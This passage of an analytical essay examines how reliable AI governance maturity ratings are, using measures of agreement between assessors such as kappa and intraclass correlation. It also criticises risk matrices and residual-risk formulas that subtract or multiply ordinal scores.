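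A good fit is evidence that there is a scale on which trait and difficulty combine by subtraction, which is the kind of structure that conjoint measurement looks for. Most rubrics have no such evidence behind them. Defenders of the original scale can argue that this structure makes it special. But the same data can also be described by a scale on which trait is divided by difficulty, and the fit gives no reason to think that equal differences in θ are equal amounts of maturity in any further sense.

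Changes in score have a definite meaning in terms of ratings. If company A moved up by 1.1 units, the odds that it is rated as having any given practice tripled. If company B moved up by 0.7 units, its odds doubled. Stretching the scale does not affect those statements. It does not follow that A also reduced its risk more than B.

The size of the unit depends on how consistent the ratings are. In the example with the incident log and the outside testers, the difficulties are 2 units apart because, among organisations with only one of the two, 88% have the log. Suppose some of the other 12% were assessors' mistakes, and more careful work raised the share to 95%. The difficulties would then be 2.9 units apart, although no organisation had changed. If all of these organisations had the log, the ratings would show that logs come before outside testers but would put no limit on the distance between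 them.

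## How far assessors agree, and what disagreement does to scores

Most AI assessments produce too few ratings for a statistical model to separate an assessor's strictness from an organisation's maturity. A simpler check is to have a second person rate the same evidence without seeing the first assessor's ratings. Inter-rater reliability is how closely the two sets of ratings match.

### Two assessors and thirty ratings

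Published checks of assessor agreement are rare for AI governance, but Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) report a small one in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. Their method rates security practices, or controls, from 0 (weakest or missing) to 3 (strongest). They used 15 of its 62 controls, the ones an outsider can check in a public code repository. A second assessor then re-rated two projects, KServe and vLLM, which are programs for running AI models. Both assessors used the same rubric, the same frozen versions of the code and the same list of evidence files for each control, and neither needed interviews. Few assessments of a company's governance could control the conditions so tightly.

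The two assessors gave the same level in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. They were one level apart in 11 of the other 12, so they agreed within one level in 96.7% of cases. The table shows the nine controls on which they differed for at least one project.

| Control | KServe, A | KServe, B | vLLM, A | vLLM, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate limits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abuse detection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
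| Checksums for released models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerability scanning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Incident response | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Threat modelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asset inventory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other controls, total | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 12 | 12 |

According to Huang and colleagues, most disputes arose where a document described a practice but the repository had no separate file to prove it. A project's documentation might mention vulnerability scanning while nothing in the code forces a scan before each release. Many maturity rubrics also separate their levels by whether a practice is "documented" or "enforced".

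Both assessors put KServe ahead, A by 4 points and B by 7. They gave vLLM the same total only because their four disagreements cancelled out, two in each direction. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that two assessors see an organisation the same way.

The choice of assessor affects the size of the gap between the projects more than their order. Assessor A rates 9, 6 and 1 of KServe's controls at or above levels 1, 2 and 3, compared with 8, 4 and 0 of vLLM's. Assessor B's counts are 10, 7 and 2 for KServe and the same as A's for vLLM. KServe has distributional dominance on both sets of ratings, so if levels are commensurable across controls, its average is higher under every common numbering. Neither assessor's ratings give KServe item-by-item dominance. A rates vLLM higher only on vulnerability scanning, while B rates KServe higher on scanning and vLLM higher only on threat modelling.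 Item-by-item dominance is sensitive to the choice of assessor because a single rating can decide whether it holds.

When the assessors disagreed, both looked at the evidence again and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. If they had kept the lower score every time, the totals would have been 13 and 10. Keeping the lower score is cautious, but it would make scores depend on the number of assessors, because the lowest of three ratings tends to be lower than the lowest of two. The rule also seems to have had no effect on the main results. The baseline scores that Huang and colleagues analyse match assessor A's in all 30 cases, including five in which B's rating was lower.

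### Agreement beyond chance

It is hard to tell whether 60% is good, because two people who rated at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Assessor A gave levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 13, 7, 9 and 1 controls, and B gave them to 12, 7, 9 and 2. If each had assigned those ratings at random, they would be expected to agree on 32% of the controls. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41. With only 30 controls, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.67.

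Kappa also depends on how varied the ratings are. Two assessors who each gave the top level to 97% of practices at random would agree 94% of the time, yet their kappa would be about zero. Kappa can be low for the same reason when nearly every company in a sample is at the bottom of a new scale, even if the assessors usually agree.

Ordinary kappa treats a dispute between levels 0 and 3 as no worse than one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties:

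weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings. The average penalty is 0.43 observed and 1.04 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.58. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the number of levels, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The averages are then 0.50 and 1.84, and kappa is 0.73.

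In a widely used set of labels from 1977, agreement of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The same ratings can fall under either label, depending on the weights used to calculate agreement.

Both kinds of weights assume a particular spacing between levels. If we number the four levels 0, 3, 4 and 5 and again square the differences, kappa falls from 0.73 to 0.65. If we number them 0, 10, 11 and 12, it falls to 0.57. The assessors' choices have not changed, but the new numbering gives more weight to disagreements about whether a control exists at all. A high quadratic kappa therefore can't justify treating the levels as equally spaced, because its calculation already assumes that they are.

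### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation makes the same assumption. It treats the levels as numbers and splits the variation in the ratings into parts:

ICC = (variance between the things rated) / (that variance + variance in assessors' strictness + remaining error)

This version measures absolute agreement. A consistency version ignores differences in how strictly assessors rate, so it would be a perfect 1 if one assessor always rated one level above the other, even though they never agreed. On the 30 ratings, the absolute version is 0.73, which matches quadratic kappa.

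An intraclass correlation depends on the sample of organisations as well as on the rubric. If assessors' errors have a variance of 0.25 and the organisations' true levels have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8. If the organisations are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the same error variance gives a correlation of 0.5. A figure from a mixed sample of banks and startups would therefore be too optimistic for a comparison of leading AI companies.

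Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled all the ratings together. Its ordinal version sets the step between neighbouring levels to the average number of ratings at those two levels. For KServe and vLLM, the two assessors together gave 25 ratings at level 0 and 14 at level 1, so the first step is 19.5. The next two are 16 and 10.5, and alpha is 0.71. Renumbering the levels doesn't change this figure, but adding many projects at level 0 would widen the first step. Spacing based on how often assessors use each level is no more likely to match differences in maturity than equal spacing is.

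We can avoid the problem by calculating ordinary kappa separately for each boundary between levels.

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the control at level 1 or above? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it at level 2 or above? | 83% | 0.63 |
| Is it at level 3? | 97% | 0.65 |

None of these figures depends on how we number the levels. They also show that the assessors agreed least often on whether a control existed, which we couldn't see from a single coefficient.

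### The software assessment trials

The largest precedent comes from software engineering in the 1990s, when an international project called SPICE tested drafts of the ISO/IEC 15504 standard. The standard was already in wide use: El Emam and Goldenson cite an estimate of about 1,250 assessments between September 1996 and June 1998. Critics complained that nobody had shown the results to be repeatable, although the SPICE trials had produced some evidence by then.

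In the agreement studies, two or more assessors attended the same interviews and read the same documents. They rated independently on a four-level scale, from "not" to "fully" adequate, then met to agree on final ratings. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, combined four such studies, covering 19 projects in 7 European organisations. Each of the 70 usable cases was one process, such as testing, in one project or organisation. The median kappa was 0.62, with a quarter of cases below 0.44 and a quarter above 0.78.

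El Emam left out one case because an assessor was extremely biased, and four because all the ratings fell in one cell of the table, so kappa could not be calculated. Removing the biased case means the benchmark slightly overstates agreement, since real assessments include biased assessors. By this standard, agreement in the ratings of AI software was poor. If we calculate unweighted kappa for each project, it is 0.25 for KServe, well inside the bottom quarter, and 0.58 for vLLM, just below the median. The comparison is rough, because 15 ratings per project are too few for a precise figure. The benchmark also ranks assessments only against each other, and El Emam notes that nobody had studied how reliability affects actual decisions.

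One of the four studies shows why agreement varies so much. In 1996, El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, studied a British aircraft manufacturer, where one internal and one external assessor rated each of 15 processes. They agreed perfectly on four. Nine passed a minimum test (kappa significantly above 0.4), and six failed for different reasons:

- On software integration and testing, the assessors agreed on 94% of ratings, but nearly all the ratings were the same, so there was too little variation to pass.
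- On software maintenance, the internal assessor was a senior manager who gave much lower ratings than the external one.
- On quality assurance and process definition, one external assessor gave lower ratings than the internal assessors did.
- On writing code and peer review, neither assessor was consistently higher, which suggests unclear definitions or too little evidence.

A later study, *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), used only external assessors, which ruled out differences between insiders and outsiders. The same two people rated 40 cases at the French drug company Sanofi. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across the five attributes they rated, and was 0.70 for the overall capability level. These figures are encouraging, but we can't compare them directly with the unweighted benchmark. The two assessors had also worked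 together before and had about 240 earlier cases between them, so they may have shared habits that a new pair would lack. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) also found generally high agreement on capability ratings, except on one practice.

Using a coarser scale had different effects in the two studies. At the aircraft company, kappa rose substantially for five processes when the researchers merged the four levels into two. At Sanofi, merging levels mostly lowered kappa. It would be unwise to cut an AI rubric from five levels to three without first checking which boundaries its assessors confuse.

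In all these trials, both assessors heard the same answers and saw the same documents. In an ordinary assessment, a different assessor might interview other people or ask better questions. The coefficients therefore measure how reliably people turn evidence into ratings, and the reliability of a whole assessment is probably lower. Dotan and colleagues' worked example shows how much the choice of evidence can matter, since OpenAI scored 1 based on a single short document.

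Disagreement can also make an assessment more expensive, because assessors need time to resolve it. *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments* (El Emam, Simon and colleagues, 1998), which used the Sanofi assessments, found that assessors who disagreed more spent longer reaching a consensus on processes covering the whole organisation, but found no such link for processes within single projects. The paper also distinguishes three causes of disagreement: assessors may record the same evidence differently, be unable to tell neighbouring levels apart, or apply consistently stricter or more lenient standards. Shared notes would help with the first, and clearer level descriptions with the second. Neither would do much about an assessor who understands the evidence and the levels but expects more from companies.

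### When experts hold different standards

Ratings of AI systems can be much less reliable than those of software processes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by language models to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist rated every response on eight factors, using a scale from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences. The pooled intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the things rated. The correlation was below 0.27 on six of the eight factors.

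Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability to 0.53. The standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that reaching 0.8 would take 11 raters in total, if the additional raters were like these three. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is the wrong remedy, because the psychiatrists were applying different standards rather than making random mistakes.

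The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly on whether a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. One gave a high rating only if the response explicitly said that it came from an AI and not from a professional, and so gave 92% of responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the responses that this psychiatrist rated 4, the stricter one rated 96% a 2. Averaging those two ratings gives 3, a score that neither psychiatrist gave those responses.

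Krippendorff's alpha on this factor was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. A constant difference in strictness between the psychiatrists can make alpha negative, even if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2. Alpha would be negative because their ratings of the same response would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time.

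This is one study with three raters, and judging a chatbot's reply to someone in distress is harder than checking whether a company keeps an incident log. But many governance criteria leave room for the same kind of dispute. SaferAI scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", reasoning that a framework should let outsiders hold a company to its commitments. An assessor who cares more about what companies do might see little difference between the two phrases. The publisher of the ratings could settle that dispute by stating which standard applies, but training assessors for longer would not settle it.

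### Language models as assessors

Companies increasingly use language models to check compliance because human review is slow and expensive. According to *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), the reliability of these models in judging whether an AI application follows different types of instruction is unverified. The paper sets out to test whether the type of instruction affects how stable the models' judgements are. No published study appears to compare a language model's governance maturity ratings with those of independent human assessors.

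The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) had two human experts and two language models rate 71 short written explanations with the same rubric. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did. The experts' justifications varied more, even when they gave the same rating, and Cotoranu concludes that agreement does not imply shared reasoning.

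High agreement between language models is weak evidence that their ratings are right. Two models trained on similar text may both give a polished policy document a 4 even when no one follows the policy. Agreement between two runs of the same model is even weaker evidence, because it is like asking the same assessor twice. A useful test would have several people rate the same evidence independently, then check whether the model differs from them more than they differ from each other.

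### What public AI ratings disclose

Readers of the best-known public ratings cannot calculate any of these coefficients. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ over the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed. Review can catch mistakes, but a reviewer who has seen a score and its justification is not an independent second assessor.

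This division of work also affects SaferAI's finding that the gap between median and best practice is largest for risk governance, because that finding compares scores from different researchers. If the researcher who scored governance used high scores more readily, the gap there would look larger. The later consistency review focused on comparing companies, so it might have missed a difference in scoring between dimensions. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can challenge a particular one. Having a second person rescore 100 of them without seeing the originals would be enough to estimate kappa to within about 0.15.

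Independent reviewers grade companies for the AI Safety Index, but the Future of Life Institute publishes only their average grades. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so differences between domains may partly reflect who graded them. Existential safety has the lowest grades in the index, possibly in part because stricter reviewers graded it. Comparisons between companies within a domain are safer if the same reviewers graded all nine companies, because a strict reviewer then lowers every company's grade.

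Published ratings disagree on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. SaferAI scores only written safety frameworks, and Meta's has more detail than Google DeepMind's on how risks could arise and on monitoring after release. The other two ratings also count things like safety research.

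That explanation is reasonable for the overall scores but weaker for the index's safety frameworks domain, where the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence but has its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The two assessments were six months apart, and both companies updated their frameworks in that period, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal comes from the updated frameworks and how much from the different graders.

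Neither result supports a firm ranking of the two frameworks. SaferAI's one-point difference is about what we would get by raising the scores on three of the 65 criteria from 25% to 50%, if those three had average weight. Two careful assessors could easily disagree by that much.

### The reliability of a difference

Subtracting scores makes disagreement between assessors more damaging. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and that the levels form an interval scale. The reliability of a rating is then the share of its variance that comes from true differences between companies. A single-rater intraclass correlation estimates this share.

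Take two ratings X and Y for each company, perhaps its scores this year and last year. Let each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so that its error variance is 0.2, and let the correlation between them be 0.6. Then

variance of X − Y = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8

error variance of X − Y = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

Half the variance in the differences is error, so their reliability is only 0.5. In general, if the two ratings have equal variances,

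reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the real variation they share but keeps the errors of both. Adding them reinforces the shared variation, so the sum has a variance of 3.2, an error variance of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.875. The dashboard's overall score can therefore be quite reliable even though error makes up half the variance in the changes used to list the biggest improvers. If the correlation between the two years' ratings were 0.7, the reliability of the changes would fall to 0.33.

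For a single company, the combined error from the two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.63 levels. Among 100 companies that had not changed, about six would appear to have risen by at least a full level, and another six to have fallen by as much. The average change across 100 companies has a much smaller error, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A survey may therefore show that companies improved overall without showing which ones improved most.

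If A's ratings of KServe and vLLM had come from one year and B's from the next, the dashboard would have shown seven controls improving and five getting worse, and KServe's total rising from 16 to 19, even though none of the code had changed. When the same assessor rates both years, any constant strictness cancels out of the difference, but an assessor who knows last year's rating may hesitate to change it.

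### Gaps to a fixed target

A gap score is as reliable as the rating it comes from only when the target is fixed. If every company has a target of 4, the gap is 4 − X, where X is the company's current level. The target adds no error or variance, so the gap's reliability is 0.8, the same as the rating's.

When targets differ between companies, the reliability of the gap depends on how people set the targets. Suppose a regulation fixes each target without error, and the targets vary as much as the ratings and correlate with them at 0.6. The variance of the gap is again 0.8, but the error variance is only 0.2, which gives a reliability of 0.75. If assessors must first judge how much harm a system could do in order to look up its target, as in the method by Surve and colleagues, errors in that judgement reduce the reliability further.

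A fixed target does not make changes in the gap more reliable than changes in the rating. If the target is 4 in both years, it cancels out, so the change in the gap is the change in the rating with the sign reversed, and its reliability is again 0.5.

### Bias in self-assessment

All these formulas treat errors as random, but a company that rates itself may err in the same direction on every statement. Suppose its staff rate each statement half a level too high on average, with additional random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.8. Averaging over 59 statements reduces the standard deviation of the random part to about 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.5. A margin of error calculated from the random part alone would be about 0.2 levels either way, so the published average would be wrong by more than twice its stated margin.

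If staff rate every item half a level too high, checking how well the items correlate with each other will not reveal it, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the correlations unchanged. Asking more staff helps only if their biases differ, and colleagues who share an interest in a good result may well be biased in the same direction. A constant bias cancels when the company compares its own scores over time. But if a large customer starts to require an average of 3, staff have a new reason to rate generously, and any resulting rise in scores will look like progress.

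An outsider can test for bias by rating a sample of the items the insider rated. We can then count who gave the higher rating in each dispute, as at the aircraft company, which requires no assumption about the spacing between levels. If the insider was higher in 10 of 12 disputes, chance would be a poor explanation, because the insider would be higher in 10 or more by chance only about 2% of the time.

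Such a result shows that the two assessors differ, but not which is right. The senior manager at the aircraft company gave harsher ratings than the outsider, so insiders do not always favour their employer. On quality assurance, the internal assessor defended his higher ratings by saying he knew things the interviewees had not mentioned. The researchers treated this as bias towards the company, but he may have been right. Asking for the missing evidence and having both assessors rate the practice again would help show whether he was.

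## Maturity scores inside AI risk ratings

Companies that rate their AI governance usually also rate the risks of their AI systems, and many risk methods combine the two ratings. These methods start with inherent risk, the level of risk before new safeguards (called controls), and estimate residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. More mature controls should leave less residual risk. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, as Spain's AI supervisory agency explains in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025).

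### Subtracting maturity from risk

No official guidance appears to tell assessors to subtract a maturity score from a risk score, but some software comes close. TrustArc's *AI Inherent Risk* describes a platform that scores inherent risk automatically and calculates residual risk after an assessment. TrustArc's questionnaire, *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), rates a control's effectiveness as 4 if the answer to a question about it is yes and 0 if the answer is no. *AI Risk Map*, a public toolkit, multiplies each control rating by a weight to calculate how much the control reduces the risk. It also caps the reduction from survey answers, so that a company cannot eliminate a risk through its answers alone.

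The simplest version of the idea is residual risk = inherent risk − control maturity. Suppose inherent risk runs from 1 to 5 and maturity from 0 to 4.

| System | Inherent risk | Control maturity | Residual risk | Residual risk if the inherent levels are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Customer chatbot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The chatbot has the higher residual risk in the first calculation and the hiring tool in the second. Yet the second numbering only doubles the first, which even a ratio scale allows. This subtraction therefore requires both equal steps within each scale and a common unit between them, so that one step of maturity removes exactly one step of risk.

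The hiring tool has the higher residual risk if and only if its higher inherent risk (5 rather than 3) outweighs its higher maturity (4 rather than 1). Someone has to judge whether it does, because this can't be determined from the ratings. If one system had both lower inherent risk and more mature controls, it would have the lower residual risk under any numbering, so subtraction would be unnecessary.

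Risk and maturity scores could in principle share a unit. Suppose each risk level meant ten times the expected annual loss of the level below, and each additional maturity level cut that loss by a factor of ten. A system at risk level 5 with controls at maturity level 2 would then have the same expected loss as an uncontrolled system at risk level 3, so 5 − 2 = 3 would be correct. But I know of no maturity rubric whose designers have shown that going from "documented" to "enforced" cuts losses by a fixed factor.

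Subtraction can also count the same control twice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, which guides Australian government bodies, defines inherent risk as the risk with baseline controls already in place. Subtracting a company-wide maturity score would credit those controls again.

Aona AI's *AI Risk Register Template* avoids the subtraction. Users rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, list the controls, and then rate likelihood and impact again. They therefore have to consider what a particular control does to a particular risk. But the instructions are to assume that the controls work as intended, which is much of what a maturity assessment is meant to check.

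### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Aona AI's template multiplies the two ratings to get a risk score, and official guidance uses the same formula. AESIA gives risk as impact times probability. *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, suggests verbal levels from "very low" to "very high", then describes risk as a product. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* explains that designers of risk matrices typically number the rows and columns from 1 to 5, write the product in each cell, and group cells with similar products into bands.

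Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1, and another has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 2. The products are 5 and 4, so the first risk ranks higher. If we number the same levels from 0 to 4, the products are 0 and 1, and the second ranks higher. Renumbering only moves the zero, which an interval scale allows, so the order of the products is meaningless even on interval scales.

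When both scales are ratio scales, changing the unit of either one does not change how the products rank. For example, expressing impact in cents instead of euros multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the ranking the same. Multiplication therefore differs from subtraction in that it requires a true zero on each scale but not a common unit.

A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells, which form 300 pairs. In 200 of them, one cell is higher on one rating and at least as high on the other, so it has the larger product under any positive numbers that keep the levels in order. In another 12 pairs, the products tie when the levels are numbered 1 to 5 as usual. The order of the remaining 88 pairs depends on how we number the levels.

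The EDPS's own matrix shows that the formula does little to determine the risk rating. In the table, we have numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and added their products in brackets.

| Likelihood | Very limited severity | Limited | Significant | Very significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Medium (4) | High (8) | Very high (12) | Very high (16) |
| High | Low (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) | Very high (12) |
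| Low | Low (2) | Medium (4) | High (6) | Very high (8) |
| Unlikely | Low (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) | Very high (4) |

A product of 4 is a medium risk in two cells and a very high risk in a third, so no cut-off points on these products can reproduce the matrix. Other numbers can reproduce it. If likelihood is scored 1, 4, 8, 16 and severity 1, 4, 16, 128, products below 16 are low, 16 is medium, 32 and 64 are high, and 128 or more is very high. Whoever filled in the matrix evidently thought the worst outcomes should count for much more than one extra step, which is a reasonable opinion about spacing that readers could not have seen from the formula alone.

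The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* rates risks with a look-up table instead of multiplying scores. An almost certain event with minor consequences is a medium risk, while an unlikely event with severe consequences is a high one, although multiplying the scores would give 10 for both. The table makes this judgement visible, so people can disagree with it. Some designers multiply the scores but add an exception for cases where the product gives the wrong rating. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* requires extra measures whenever severity is 7 or more, even if the product would put the risk in the "low" band.

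### Matrices that rank the smaller risk higher

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known criticism of these tables, concerns risks that we can measure. It showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a quantitatively smaller risk, and that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because its rankings are worse than random.

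His example has two categories for frequency and two for severity. The matrix rates a hazard low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity, and the boundary between low and high is 0.5 on both scales. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

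Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order, although its low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The reversal appeared only when they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, were rated medium, while a virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

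Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. I would put less weight on their finding that the problem is limited. They tested only 12 infections, so most of the matrix was empty. The "true" risks were also based on severity figures that were themselves judgements, from 10 for a very mild infection to 100,000 for a deadly one, so the test partly compares one way of numbering severity with another.

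Julian Talbot, a practitioner who defends risk matrices, objects that Cox's paper has a poor table of consequences and almost no descriptions of likelihood levels. Better descriptions would help assessors choose a level, but they would help with the ranking only if they also said how large the levels are. *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II* (2024) reviewed the mathematics and concluded that the existing evidence suggests the matrices are unreliable. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative estimates instead. But Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that standard probability models mislead when attackers study the defences and adapt.

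Showing readers the spacing between steps seems to help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix was not always better than plain text, but people understood it better when its labels showed that the steps were unequal. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells grow with the risk, as in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register. People using this version answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

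### What moved KServe's risk index

The security method by Huang and colleagues uses ratings of security controls to calculate a total risk score. Its two assessors agreed on 60% of their ratings. The method gives each of 54 attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a feasibility level from 0 to 3. If a project lacks a control that is essential against a technique, feasibility is 3. It falls to 0 only when every essential control is at full strength and the supporting ones are adequate. The Feasibility Impact Summary Index multiplies each technique's feasibility by its impact, also rated from 0 to 3, and adds up the products.

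Huang and colleagues then asked what would happen if five open-source projects each raised the same eight controls to level 3, the highest. One of the projects, KServe, already had one of the eight at that level. Raising the other seven would increase its total control score from 16 to 29 out of 45.

| KServe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques at feasibility 3 | 19 | 19 |
| Techniques at feasibility 2 | 9 | 9 |
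| Techniques at feasibility 1 | 24 | 17 |
| Techniques at feasibility 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Index | 198 | 184 |
| Largest single product | 6 | 6 |
| Share of techniques at level 2 or above | 51.85% | 51.85% |

The whole drop from 198 to 184 comes from seven techniques whose feasibility fell from 1 to 0. The 28 most feasible techniques remained just as feasible because the defences against them did not improve. A company that subtracted its higher control score from its inherent risk would have reported a large improvement, even against attacks that were as feasible as before.

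The index falls by 7% when the levels are numbered 0 to 3. It would fall by 5% if they were numbered 1 to 4, and by 12% if they were numbered 0, 10, 11 and 12. The index falls under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, because no technique became more feasible, but the size of the fall depends on the numbers chosen.

The impact ratings affect the index just as much. Huang and colleagues could not see how anyone deploys these public projects, so they set every impact at 2. The index would not fall if the owner of a real system rated the impact of those seven techniques at 0, but it would fall by 21 if the owner rated them at 3.

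With equal impacts, the index ranks the five projects in the same order under any feasibility numbering applied to all of them, both before and after hardening, because their feasibility counts are far enough apart. The ranking of their improvements, however, depends on the numbering. Ultralytics improved by 42 points and TorchServe by 38, but TorchServe would have improved more if the step from feasibility 2 to 3 were over three times the step from 1 to 2. Some security teams would probably accept a step that large, since level 3 means that an essential defence is missing altogether.

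The index also depends on which controls can substitute for one another. In the main version, some controls are mandatory and others are alternatives. Under a stricter mapping, every control linked to a defence is mandatory, so the weakest one determines the defence's strength. All 54 techniques then have a feasibility of 3 in all five projects, and the index is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324 both before and after hardening. Under a more permissive mapping, where any linked control is enough, KServe's index falls by 10%. Huang and colleagues take the strict result as a sign that the mapping is too severe to distinguish projects, and suggest checking whether it puts more than about 90% of techniques at the top level.

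They also made two real changes to a copy of KServe's code, adding an automatic inventory of software components and a security scan. The scores for those two controls rose by a combined five points. One technique's feasibility rating fell from 1 to 0, which lowers the index by 2.

Huang and colleagues call the index a "bounded heuristic summary" and say that feasibility is not a probability. Their primary evidence is the measures that use only the order of the levels, including the worst case and the share of techniques at level 2 or above. Neither of these two measures changed for KServe. The number of techniques at each level is more informative than either, because it shows that seven techniques improved and 28 did not.

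### Whether higher maturity means less harm

All these calculations assume that mature controls reduce harm. For AI governance, the evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, with five levels and 12 domains. In 750 simulated runs across five business scenarios, organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1 and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. The differences between all levels were statistically significant, with averages more than two standard deviations apart.

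Those figures describe a computer program's output. To simulate incidents at each maturity level, a modeller has to decide how governance affects them. If the modeller assumes that each step up a level cuts incidents by 60%, level 5 will have about 97% fewer than level 1, and enough runs will make that difference statistically significant at any chosen threshold. The significance test shows that the gap is larger than the program's random variation, but it doesn't test the assumption that produced the gap. A simulation can still be useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but evidence for the assumptions has to come from real incidents.

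*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* has the same limitation. In its simulations, only organisations that used the paper's own governance framework reached level 2, and they did so in 18–21% of runs. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the maturity model can distinguish between governance conditions, which is a weaker claim than saying patients would be safer.

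Telukunta and colleagues used public records instead. They report that 82% of documented failures of deployed AI agents involved more than one layer of their framework, and that all 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest maturity band. The first finding may help companies decide where to look for trouble. But the data cannot show whether maturity prevents failures, because they include no mature deployments for comparison. Naik and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the levels of their model for agents, and they propose a study to do so. No field study appears to have linked any AI governance maturity score to later incidents.

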